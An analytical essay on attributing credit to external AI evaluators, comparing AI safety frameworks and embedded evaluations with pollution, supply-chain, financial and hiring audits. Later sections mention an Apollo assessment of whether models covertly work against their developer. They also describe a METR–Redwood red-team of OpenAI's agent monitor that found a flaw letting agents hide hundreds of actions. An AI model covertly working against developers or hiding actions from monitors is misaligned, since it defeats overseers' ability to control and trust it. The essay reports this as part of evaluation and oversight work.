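Some people worked on both sides of the exchange. METR credits Christiano with much of the content of its proposal. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals. The forum discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the first trustees of the body that Anthropic must consult before changing its policy. One participant in the discussion was surprised to see the "network" around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in so many powerful roles.

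These links explain how the idea could have reached Anthropic so quickly. They also make it harder to credit METR as an organisation, because Christiano might have taken the same idea to Anthropic himself if ARC Evals had never existed. The surprise about the trustees is not evidence that a funder asked for the policy.

Governments probably did more than METR to get other companies to adopt frameworks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Three companies had detailed policies before the summit, and nine others had published theirs by December 2025. Even Google DeepMind's framework came out just days before the meeting. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post from that week, expressed the hope that the company had been rushing to meet the date and would share something stronger later. That was an outsider's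 guess, but the timing supports it.

Most likely, METR and Christiano supplied much of the design, and governments pressed companies to adopt policies. If so, METR contributed to the nine later policies without itself persuading those companies. It may also have led companies to publish frameworks sooner, since a government can more easily ask for a document once a company has published an example.

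By 2026, companies also had a legal reason to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, and comply with it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models haven't yet reached. Regulators may have taken these ideas from the voluntary policies, but a large developer would now need a framework even if METR had never proposed one.

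Wan and colleagues point out that Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework after the Code named it as a systemic risk. OpenAI had already covered persuasion in 2023, but the matching term and the timing make the Code the more likely source.

### Credit for adoption and blame for dilution

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. In February 2026, the company replaced that policy with one that no longer commits it to stopping unilaterally.

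GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out the company's reasons for changing its policy. Anthropic argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it stopped while others carried on. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very costly protections or a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the retreat as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

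Even if METR deserves some credit for the original promises, it would be responsible for their weakening only if it had caused the retreat, and there is little sign that it did. Competition would have put the same pressure on Anthropic no matter who had first suggested the policy. Holden Karnofsky helped METR with the wording of the 2023 proposal and later advocated the changes at Anthropic, but he wasn't at the company when it made the original commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His part in both shows that an early contributor changed his mind or had never favoured strict promises, but it doesn't make METR responsible for what he did at Anthropic.

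METR's proposal did, however, leave room for a similar exception. It said that a developer might continue in some scenarios if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR therefore can't treat an exception for competitors as entirely foreign to its idea, although the conditions it proposed were much stricter than a fear of falling behind.

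Anthropic's argument about thresholds raises a more serious problem for METR, because it concerns the original design. A company that has to stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find one. Anthropic benefits from this argument, since it justifies a looser policy, but the incentive is real. If the incentive led companies to understate what their models could do, any account of METR's influence should include that harm along with the benefits.

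Public reliance on a promise can also do harm. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding. People who believed this may have worried less about the company or seen less need for regulation. METR had tried to keep people from thinking regulation was less necessary. It wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and in October 2023 it edited its proposal after readers worried that it presented them as a substitute for law.

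METR should at least stop counting commitments that developers have dropped. Most major developers have still adopted safety frameworks, but those frameworks are weaker than they were in 2024. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, and METR should get credit for it only for those months. Other parts of the frameworks have expanded, including external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on how to select external reviewers and what access to give them, which is close to the accountability METR had asked for.

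### Written promises and actual conduct

Deleting a promise to pause changes a company's conduct only when it builds a model for which it would otherwise have paused. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that has happened, so the rewrite of its policy is clear evidence of a weaker commitment but much weaker evidence that any particular release was less safe.

The same caution applies to new promises. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 but aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. Anyone who dated the change in practice from publication would have been more than half a year too early.

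A promise to publish something is the easiest kind to check. The Seoul commitment led to many new frameworks, but only twelve companies in the world had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies that made the commitment had still not done so.

Promises about what happens inside a company are harder to check. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of the sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. It found the least public evidence for the commitment to protect model weights from theft. Eleven companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024, though they may still have protected their weights without disclosing it.

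In 2025 Wan and colleagues found that eight of thirteen companies disclosed security measures, and they credit their own index with prompting some of the disclosures. The two sets of companies are different, so the figures can't be compared directly. Even comparable figures would show only that more companies were describing their security, not that more had improved it.

Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised what they saw as a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. But several of their examples, such as the lack of measurable thresholds, are flaws in what companies have written and don't show a company failing to do what it said it would. The 2026 edition has a better example. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks for quality, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it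 by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

Promises that depend on a threshold are the hardest to check, because the company usually decides whether a model has reached it. In November 2026, for example, METR and Anthropic applied the same written policy but disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A reader with only the text could not have told whether Anthropic was following it.

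## Experiments and legal mandates that change how auditors work

Companies that volunteer for an audit may improve afterwards because they were careful to begin with. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning companies to different kinds of audit. No one has published an experiment of this kind on AI developers, but four economists ran one on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

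### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations, the High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants, in addition to the regulator's inspections. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

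The rules were strict on paper. A plant that filed no report risked closure, an auditor that filed a false one could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and that an auditor known for strictness would lose business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable.

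Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
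- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants that were still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

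The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for suspended particles, such as soot and dust, but 59% were over it in the rechecks. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just inside the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
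| Particle readings just inside the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though it clearly didn't end them.

#### Why the credit goes to the arrangement

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms behaved differently in each. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. This suggests that the reformed system did more than attract honest firms. An auditor that reported truthfully at one plant may have filed a flattering report on another in the same season, so it would be odd to give that auditor much personal credit for its honesty.

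The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. The pollution levels that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered. But the parts also depend on one another. Rechecks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract clients.

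#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Nearly all of the difference came from cleaner wastewater, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. One standard measure of water pollution is how much oxygen microbes use to break down the waste. If that measure fell by the average for water pollutants, it fell by about 61 milligrams per litre, at plants that averaged 191 against a legal limit of 30.

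This result is less secure than the one about honesty because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because an honest audit report put them at much greater risk of severe penalties than other plants. When the Board's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

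Auditors advised plants on controlling pollution under both systems, but the results seem to come much more from fear of penalties than from good advice. A similar reform might make AI evaluators far more truthful without making any developer safer if no regulator acts on their findings, unless customers, investors or the press punish the developer instead.

The trial also had no group of plants without auditors. It compared two ways of auditing, so its results don't show how much cleaner Gujarat was than it would have been without audits.

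The regulator later changed its rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes guidelines from 2015 that require auditors to be assigned at random, and 3ie reports that the new scheme cited the trial. Both organizations have an interest in reporting that the trial had influence, since the economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, and 3ie helped fund the study. Still, this influence is better documented than almost any in AI, because the regulator helped run the trial, adopted the arrangement it tested and cited the results.

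#### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most directly to AI evaluation. Duflo and colleagues say that in every market they know of, the audited company hires its own auditor, and many AI evaluators also depend on developers for work or access. Rechecking carries over too, at least for tests that a second team can repeat.

Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, a numerical limit for each pollutant and instruments that could settle a dispute. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and reviewers can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did. Auditors in Gujarat were also easy to swap, whereas an outsider may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues expect a similar problem with financial auditors, who must learn a client's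 books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

### Inspectors in supplier factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private inspectors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. These inspections can fail badly. In 2012, inspectors certified that a Pakistani factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

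Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) recount this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Each factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory over time.

| Circumstance | Difference in violations recorded |
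|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team had both men and women, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course in auditing | 2% more |

Graduate degrees made no clear difference. More experienced teams recorded more violations, but each extra year added less.

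Nobody rechecked these factories, so the study shows only what inspectors recorded. A factory might really have been safer in the years when it paid for its own audit. Short and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain the result, because the brands nearly always decided who paid and, according to interviews, didn't base the decision on a factory's record. The researchers also found that the auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability. These practices make the comparisons fairly good for an observational study, though weaker than random assignment would.

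The 8% gap is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, but it reflects only who paid the auditor, and the brand usually still decided which factories to inspect. Gujarat's reform changed who chose the auditor, what the auditor earned and whether anyone checked its work.

These findings give reason to be cautious about any count of violations that falls over time. A factory's second audit recorded 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth recorded 2.8 fewer. An auditing company could present this as proof that its inspections work, and some of the improvement may be real. But bringing back a previous inspector and having the supplier pay for the audit would together lower the count by about 12%, even if nothing in the factory had changed. That is nearly 0.8 violations, almost as much as the whole drop between a first and second audit. Short and colleagues allow for both factors in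 their analysis, but an auditor reporting on its own success might not. The count may also fall because factories learn what inspectors look for.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the study's results support having someone other than the audited company pay auditors, and rotating auditors so that long-term clients don't capture them. For AI, rotation has an obvious drawback, because a returning evaluator knows where to look. Rotating some members of a team each year might keep most of that knowledge while adding someone with no loyalty to earlier findings.

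*Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020) later used the same kind of data to study which suppliers improved. Suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure, and when well-trained auditors worked within a programme that signalled cooperation. As in Gujarat, the auditors seem to have had more effect when someone else was ready to impose consequences on a firm for a bad report.

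### Enron and the client too valuable to lose

The standard example of an auditor with too much at stake is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners who were worried about Enron's accounting met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it and, according to a record of the meeting, noted that fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an in-house expert, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

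Partners at an audit firm may risk its reputation for a client they depend on, though people often argue that a famous auditor wouldn't do this for one client. Enron's payments were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain by taking that risk. But the partners who worked with Enron depended on it far more than the rest of the firm did. An AI evaluator with many clients could face the same problem if the team examining a developer depended on that developer for most of its work.

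The Enron scandal alone can't show how often fees corrupt an audit, and Andersen's partners may have believed they could manage the risk. After Enron, Congress set up a body to oversee auditors and limited the other services they could sell to audit clients. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

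### New York City's bias audits

Laws that require audits can serve as natural experiments, in which a legal rule determines the comparison groups instead of a random draw like the one in Gujarat. Researchers compare companies the law covers with similar ones it doesn't, or compare the same companies before and after it takes effect.

New York City's Local Law 144, the first such law for commercial algorithms, took effect in July 2023. It requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited for race and gender bias every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tools. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70, below the 0.80 that US practice commonly treats as a warning sign.

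For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit that they could find.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a tool is covered. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has nothing to audit or is ignoring the law. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

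It also ruins the natural experiment. Suppose only the 18 employers with published reports had audits, and the audits made their hiring 10 points fairer on some scale. The average improvement across all 391 employers would be less than half a point, which a study would probably miss. Looking only at the 18 would be no better, because the published audits are likely to be the flattering ones. An employer with an embarrassing result could drop the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it.

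The city did little to clear this up. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*, city officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

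The Comptroller rechecked the city officials' work, much as the engineers rechecked the work of Gujarat's auditors, and both found far more problems than were first reported. In New York, though, the cause was more likely a careless search, since the officials had no client to please.

A court in Gujarat and a city council in New York both ordered audits. About 70% of the plants in the Gujarat trial filed a report in a typical year, under threat of losing their water and power, but the reports were often false. In New York, most of the reports may never have been written. A legislature that wants audits to change anything has to prevent both false reports and missing ones.

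### Illinois from 2028

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

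Other legislators are taking a similar approach. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois requirement with the EU Digital Services Act's audits of online platforms and with South Carolina's code for services that children use.

The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer with an unambitious framework could therefore pass. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft's summary of the law. But the developer itself hires the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

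Comparing Illinois with California and New York is unlikely to isolate the effect of Illinois's audit requirement, because the same developers operate in all three states. A company that tightens its testing because of an Illinois auditor will almost certainly do so for its Californian users as well, which leaves no unaffected group. The laws would otherwise suit a comparison, since DLA Piper (2026) describes them as very similar apart from the audits, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts that advocates had sought audits in California and New York and failed.

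Comparing developers' conduct before and after the audits start is more promising. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year earlier than the audits. If developers followed their own frameworks no better during 2027 but much better in 2028, the audits would be a more likely cause than the duty to publish. The comparison would make the Illinois audits look less effective than they are if developers improved during 2027 in anticipation of them, or if developers were audited earlier under the White House accord.

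Researchers could also use the revenue threshold to compare a developer that earns $510 million with one that earns $490 million, since the two should be alike in most ways apart from the audit, though there may be no such pair. Developers will also cross the threshold at different times. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a newcomer's duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is later than the start of 2028. If several developers each improved soon after their own first audit, in different years, an industry-wide scandal or technical advance would not explain the pattern well. Rapid growth still might, because a company that has just passed $500 million has probably also hired more safety staff.

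All these comparisons need a baseline, which the audit reports can't provide because there won't be any for 2027. Outside researchers would have to start collecting baseline data soon, for instance by attacking every developer's safeguards in the same way each year, whether or not the developer was due for an audit.

Illinois could learn more by adopting the rechecks used in Gujarat. Suppose auditors examined six developers and checked 50 claims at each, such as whether the company had run a promised test before release. The state could then have a second auditor recheck a random 20% of the 300 claims, or 60 in total. Six companies are too few for most statistics, but 60 rechecked claims would give a reasonable idea of how often the first auditors had been too generous. The rechecks would be less useful for judging whether the audits had made anybody safer.

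### External evaluations under the EU code

The EU's voluntary code for advanced AI relies on evaluators instead of auditors. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, a company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially, and 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations.

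There are two exemptions, and both could be useful to researchers.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant capability tests. A model just above this limit should pose nearly the same dangers as one just below it, but would get an outside evaluation. If companies found and fixed more problems in the models just above the limit, the evaluators would be a plausible reason. But companies decide for themselves whether a model qualifies for the exemption, which weakens this inference, because a company that wanted to avoid an evaluation could choose a convenient model for comparison.

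The second exemption covers a company that searched early and properly for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but still failed to appoint one. If evaluators were booked up that month, the model would have missed its evaluation for a reason unrelated to its safety, almost as if it had been excluded by a random draw. Such a case would be much less useful if evaluators had declined because the company offered them poor access.

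The code also requires a company to tell the EU's AI Office, before releasing a model, whether and how outside evaluators' input informed its decision to release it. The company must attach any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that. When it updates its report to the Office, it must record what changed and why.

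Nobody has asked developers for this so systematically before. Officials could compare an evaluator's findings with the company's account of its response across many models, including cases where it did nothing. A company also has more reason to be accurate with a regulator than in a blog post. The public will see much less, since companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could fix much of that by publishing totals, such as how many releases went ahead unchanged after an outside evaluation.

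### Who deserves credit when the law compels the audit

Suppose a law requires a developer to undergo an audit, and the developer fixes 12 problems in a year. Without the law, it would have invited a friendly evaluator and fixed 7. With the law but a mediocre auditor, it would have fixed 10. The law therefore added 5 fixes, and the auditor added 2 compared with the mediocre one that would have replaced it. Those 2 also depended on the law, so they are already counted in its 5.

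When the law requires an audit, the individual auditor deserves little credit for the resulting changes, because somebody is guaranteed to do the job. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it had room for, so if one had withdrawn, another would have produced much the same report. A good auditor can still deserve a lot of credit if its likely replacement would have missed something serious. This is more plausible in AI, where few people have the skills.

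Randomly assigning auditors would make it possible to measure their influence on clients. If plants choose their own auditors, an auditor whose clients mostly look clean may be lenient or may attract cleaner plants. Random assignment rules out the second explanation, so any lasting differences between auditors' clients come from the auditors. Measuring those differences takes dozens of clients per auditor, however, and there are too few AI developers for that.

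Legislators shouldn't get all the remaining credit either. Gujarat's High Court ordered audits in 1996, and more than a decade later the reports were still largely false. The order made the later improvement possible, but it also took farmers willing to sue, economists who redesigned the system, a regulator that allowed the redesign and punished the worst polluters, and auditors who took the measurements. The regulator needed the redesign to get reliable reports it could act on, and without penalties the dirtiest plants would have had little reason to clean up.

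The Illinois legislature will be in the same position as the court in 2028. It can fairly take credit for the audits' existence from the first day, but not for safer AI until somebody has checked whether the audits are honest and whether developers changed anything because of them.

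## How commercial motives distort the evidence

In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firms filed honest or flattering reports depending on who had chosen and paid them. AI evaluators face similar pressure. Even nonprofit evaluators depend on developers for access, if not for money, and developers need to appear well examined. These motives exaggerate an evaluator's influence when they lead to it being credited with changes it didn't cause, or to findings that developers ignored being kept from the public. They hide its influence when a change it did cause leaves no public record.

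### Who pays the evaluators

Auditee-pays means that the examined company chooses and pays its examiner. Financial auditing works this way, but only part of AI evaluation does.

METR is among the intermediaries least exposed to commercial motives. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units of text that developers normally bill for.

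Transluce took no money from developers as organisations in 2025, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. However, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that OpenAI employees gave 6% of its 2025 revenue out of their personal holdings and Anthropic employees gave 32%, a total of 38%. The share from people with a stake in those companies could be higher, because Transluce counts only donors who were employees when they gave, which leaves out former employees who still hold shares.

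Apollo Research started with money from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded OpenAI, and Apollo now has a product to sell.

Commercial testers have closer ties to developers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies are therefore each other's customers, and neither would gain from a public dispute.

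Goodfire sells tools for working out what happens inside a model. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, talked to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while trying to understand their models' break-ins. The acquisition price discussed was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a Chinese summary of the story. Goodfire did not sell because its managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. In November, Goodfire became one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

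Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, too little to give it much influence over the company. Goodfire's hope of selling to every developer, or of a later offer from OpenAI, is a much better reason to doubt that it would embarrass OpenAI in public. The talks also provide evidence that most evaluators lack, because a company that considers paying $5 billion for an examiner's methods probably finds them useful. That is stronger evidence than thanks, which a company can offer whether or not it finds the methods useful. But even if OpenAI finds the technology useful, that doesn't show that Goodfire has changed how OpenAI handles safety.

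Relying on donations doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funders and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Readers would not trust a group with similar ties to BP and Shell to examine those companies. The links are real and relevant, but they are not evidence that a donor has ever softened a finding. Many of the same donors give because they are afraid of AI, which could just as easily push an evaluator towards alarm.

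### Choosing the examiner and the questions

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. The terms below come from a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*; from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026); and from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

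| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | No end date reported |
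| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people; selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second study, of monitoring, is not yet settled | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | METR's own report, subject to redaction | Not reported |
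| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Signals from inside the models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published later | Not reported |

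OpenAI's terms are much narrower. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it agreed to less. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

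When a developer controls the scope of an evaluation, this inflates the evaluator's apparent success, as in the gpt-oss review, and can also reduce what the evaluator achieves. Suppose an evaluator would find ten flaws in the areas a developer offers and ten elsewhere, and the developer would fix nine of the first ten but only two of the others. If the evaluator examines only the areas offered, 90% of its findings lead to fixes. If it could examine everything, the rate would fall to 55%, but its findings would lead to eleven fixes instead of nine.

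The rules about staff affect attribution more directly. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo, "We rebuilt the monitor because of your question," that would be about the best possible evidence of influence, but Apollo might need OpenAI's attestation to publish it. The same would apply if an engineer said that the company had planned the rebuild in August. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

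Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR is therefore better placed than anyone has been to learn whether a fix was already scheduled, if it asks. At OpenAI, the most promising arrangement for this purpose is the second stage of Transluce's work, which should include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

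### Dependence on the next invitation

METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

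Anthropic's three-tier system for evaluators makes the incentive unusually plain. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where an evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. There may be good reasons to start a new partner on a small job, but this arrangement gives SecureBio an incentive to review Anthropic favorably.

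When evaluators are tactful about findings that a developer ignored, outsiders hear mostly about the fixes, so the evaluators' success rate looks higher than it is. An evaluator that depends on a developer may also ask for less, which reduces its real influence without outsiders being able to tell.

How much this matters depends on what an evaluator could do without a developer's permission. Of the fifteen assessments that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, says that being shut out by developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. Redwood's praise for a developer should therefore count for a little more than praise from an organisation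 that would have to close if it were shut out.

### Redacted evidence

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. The fear is reasonable, since the information that best explains a risk is often what a competitor would most like to have.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and METR and Redwood were not free to disclose any removals. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that one of the flaws the researchers found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions.

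METR got better terms for its next large project, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from mid-August to late October and used internal data and interviews with staff. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and its report included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

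Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one if you share METR's worries, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

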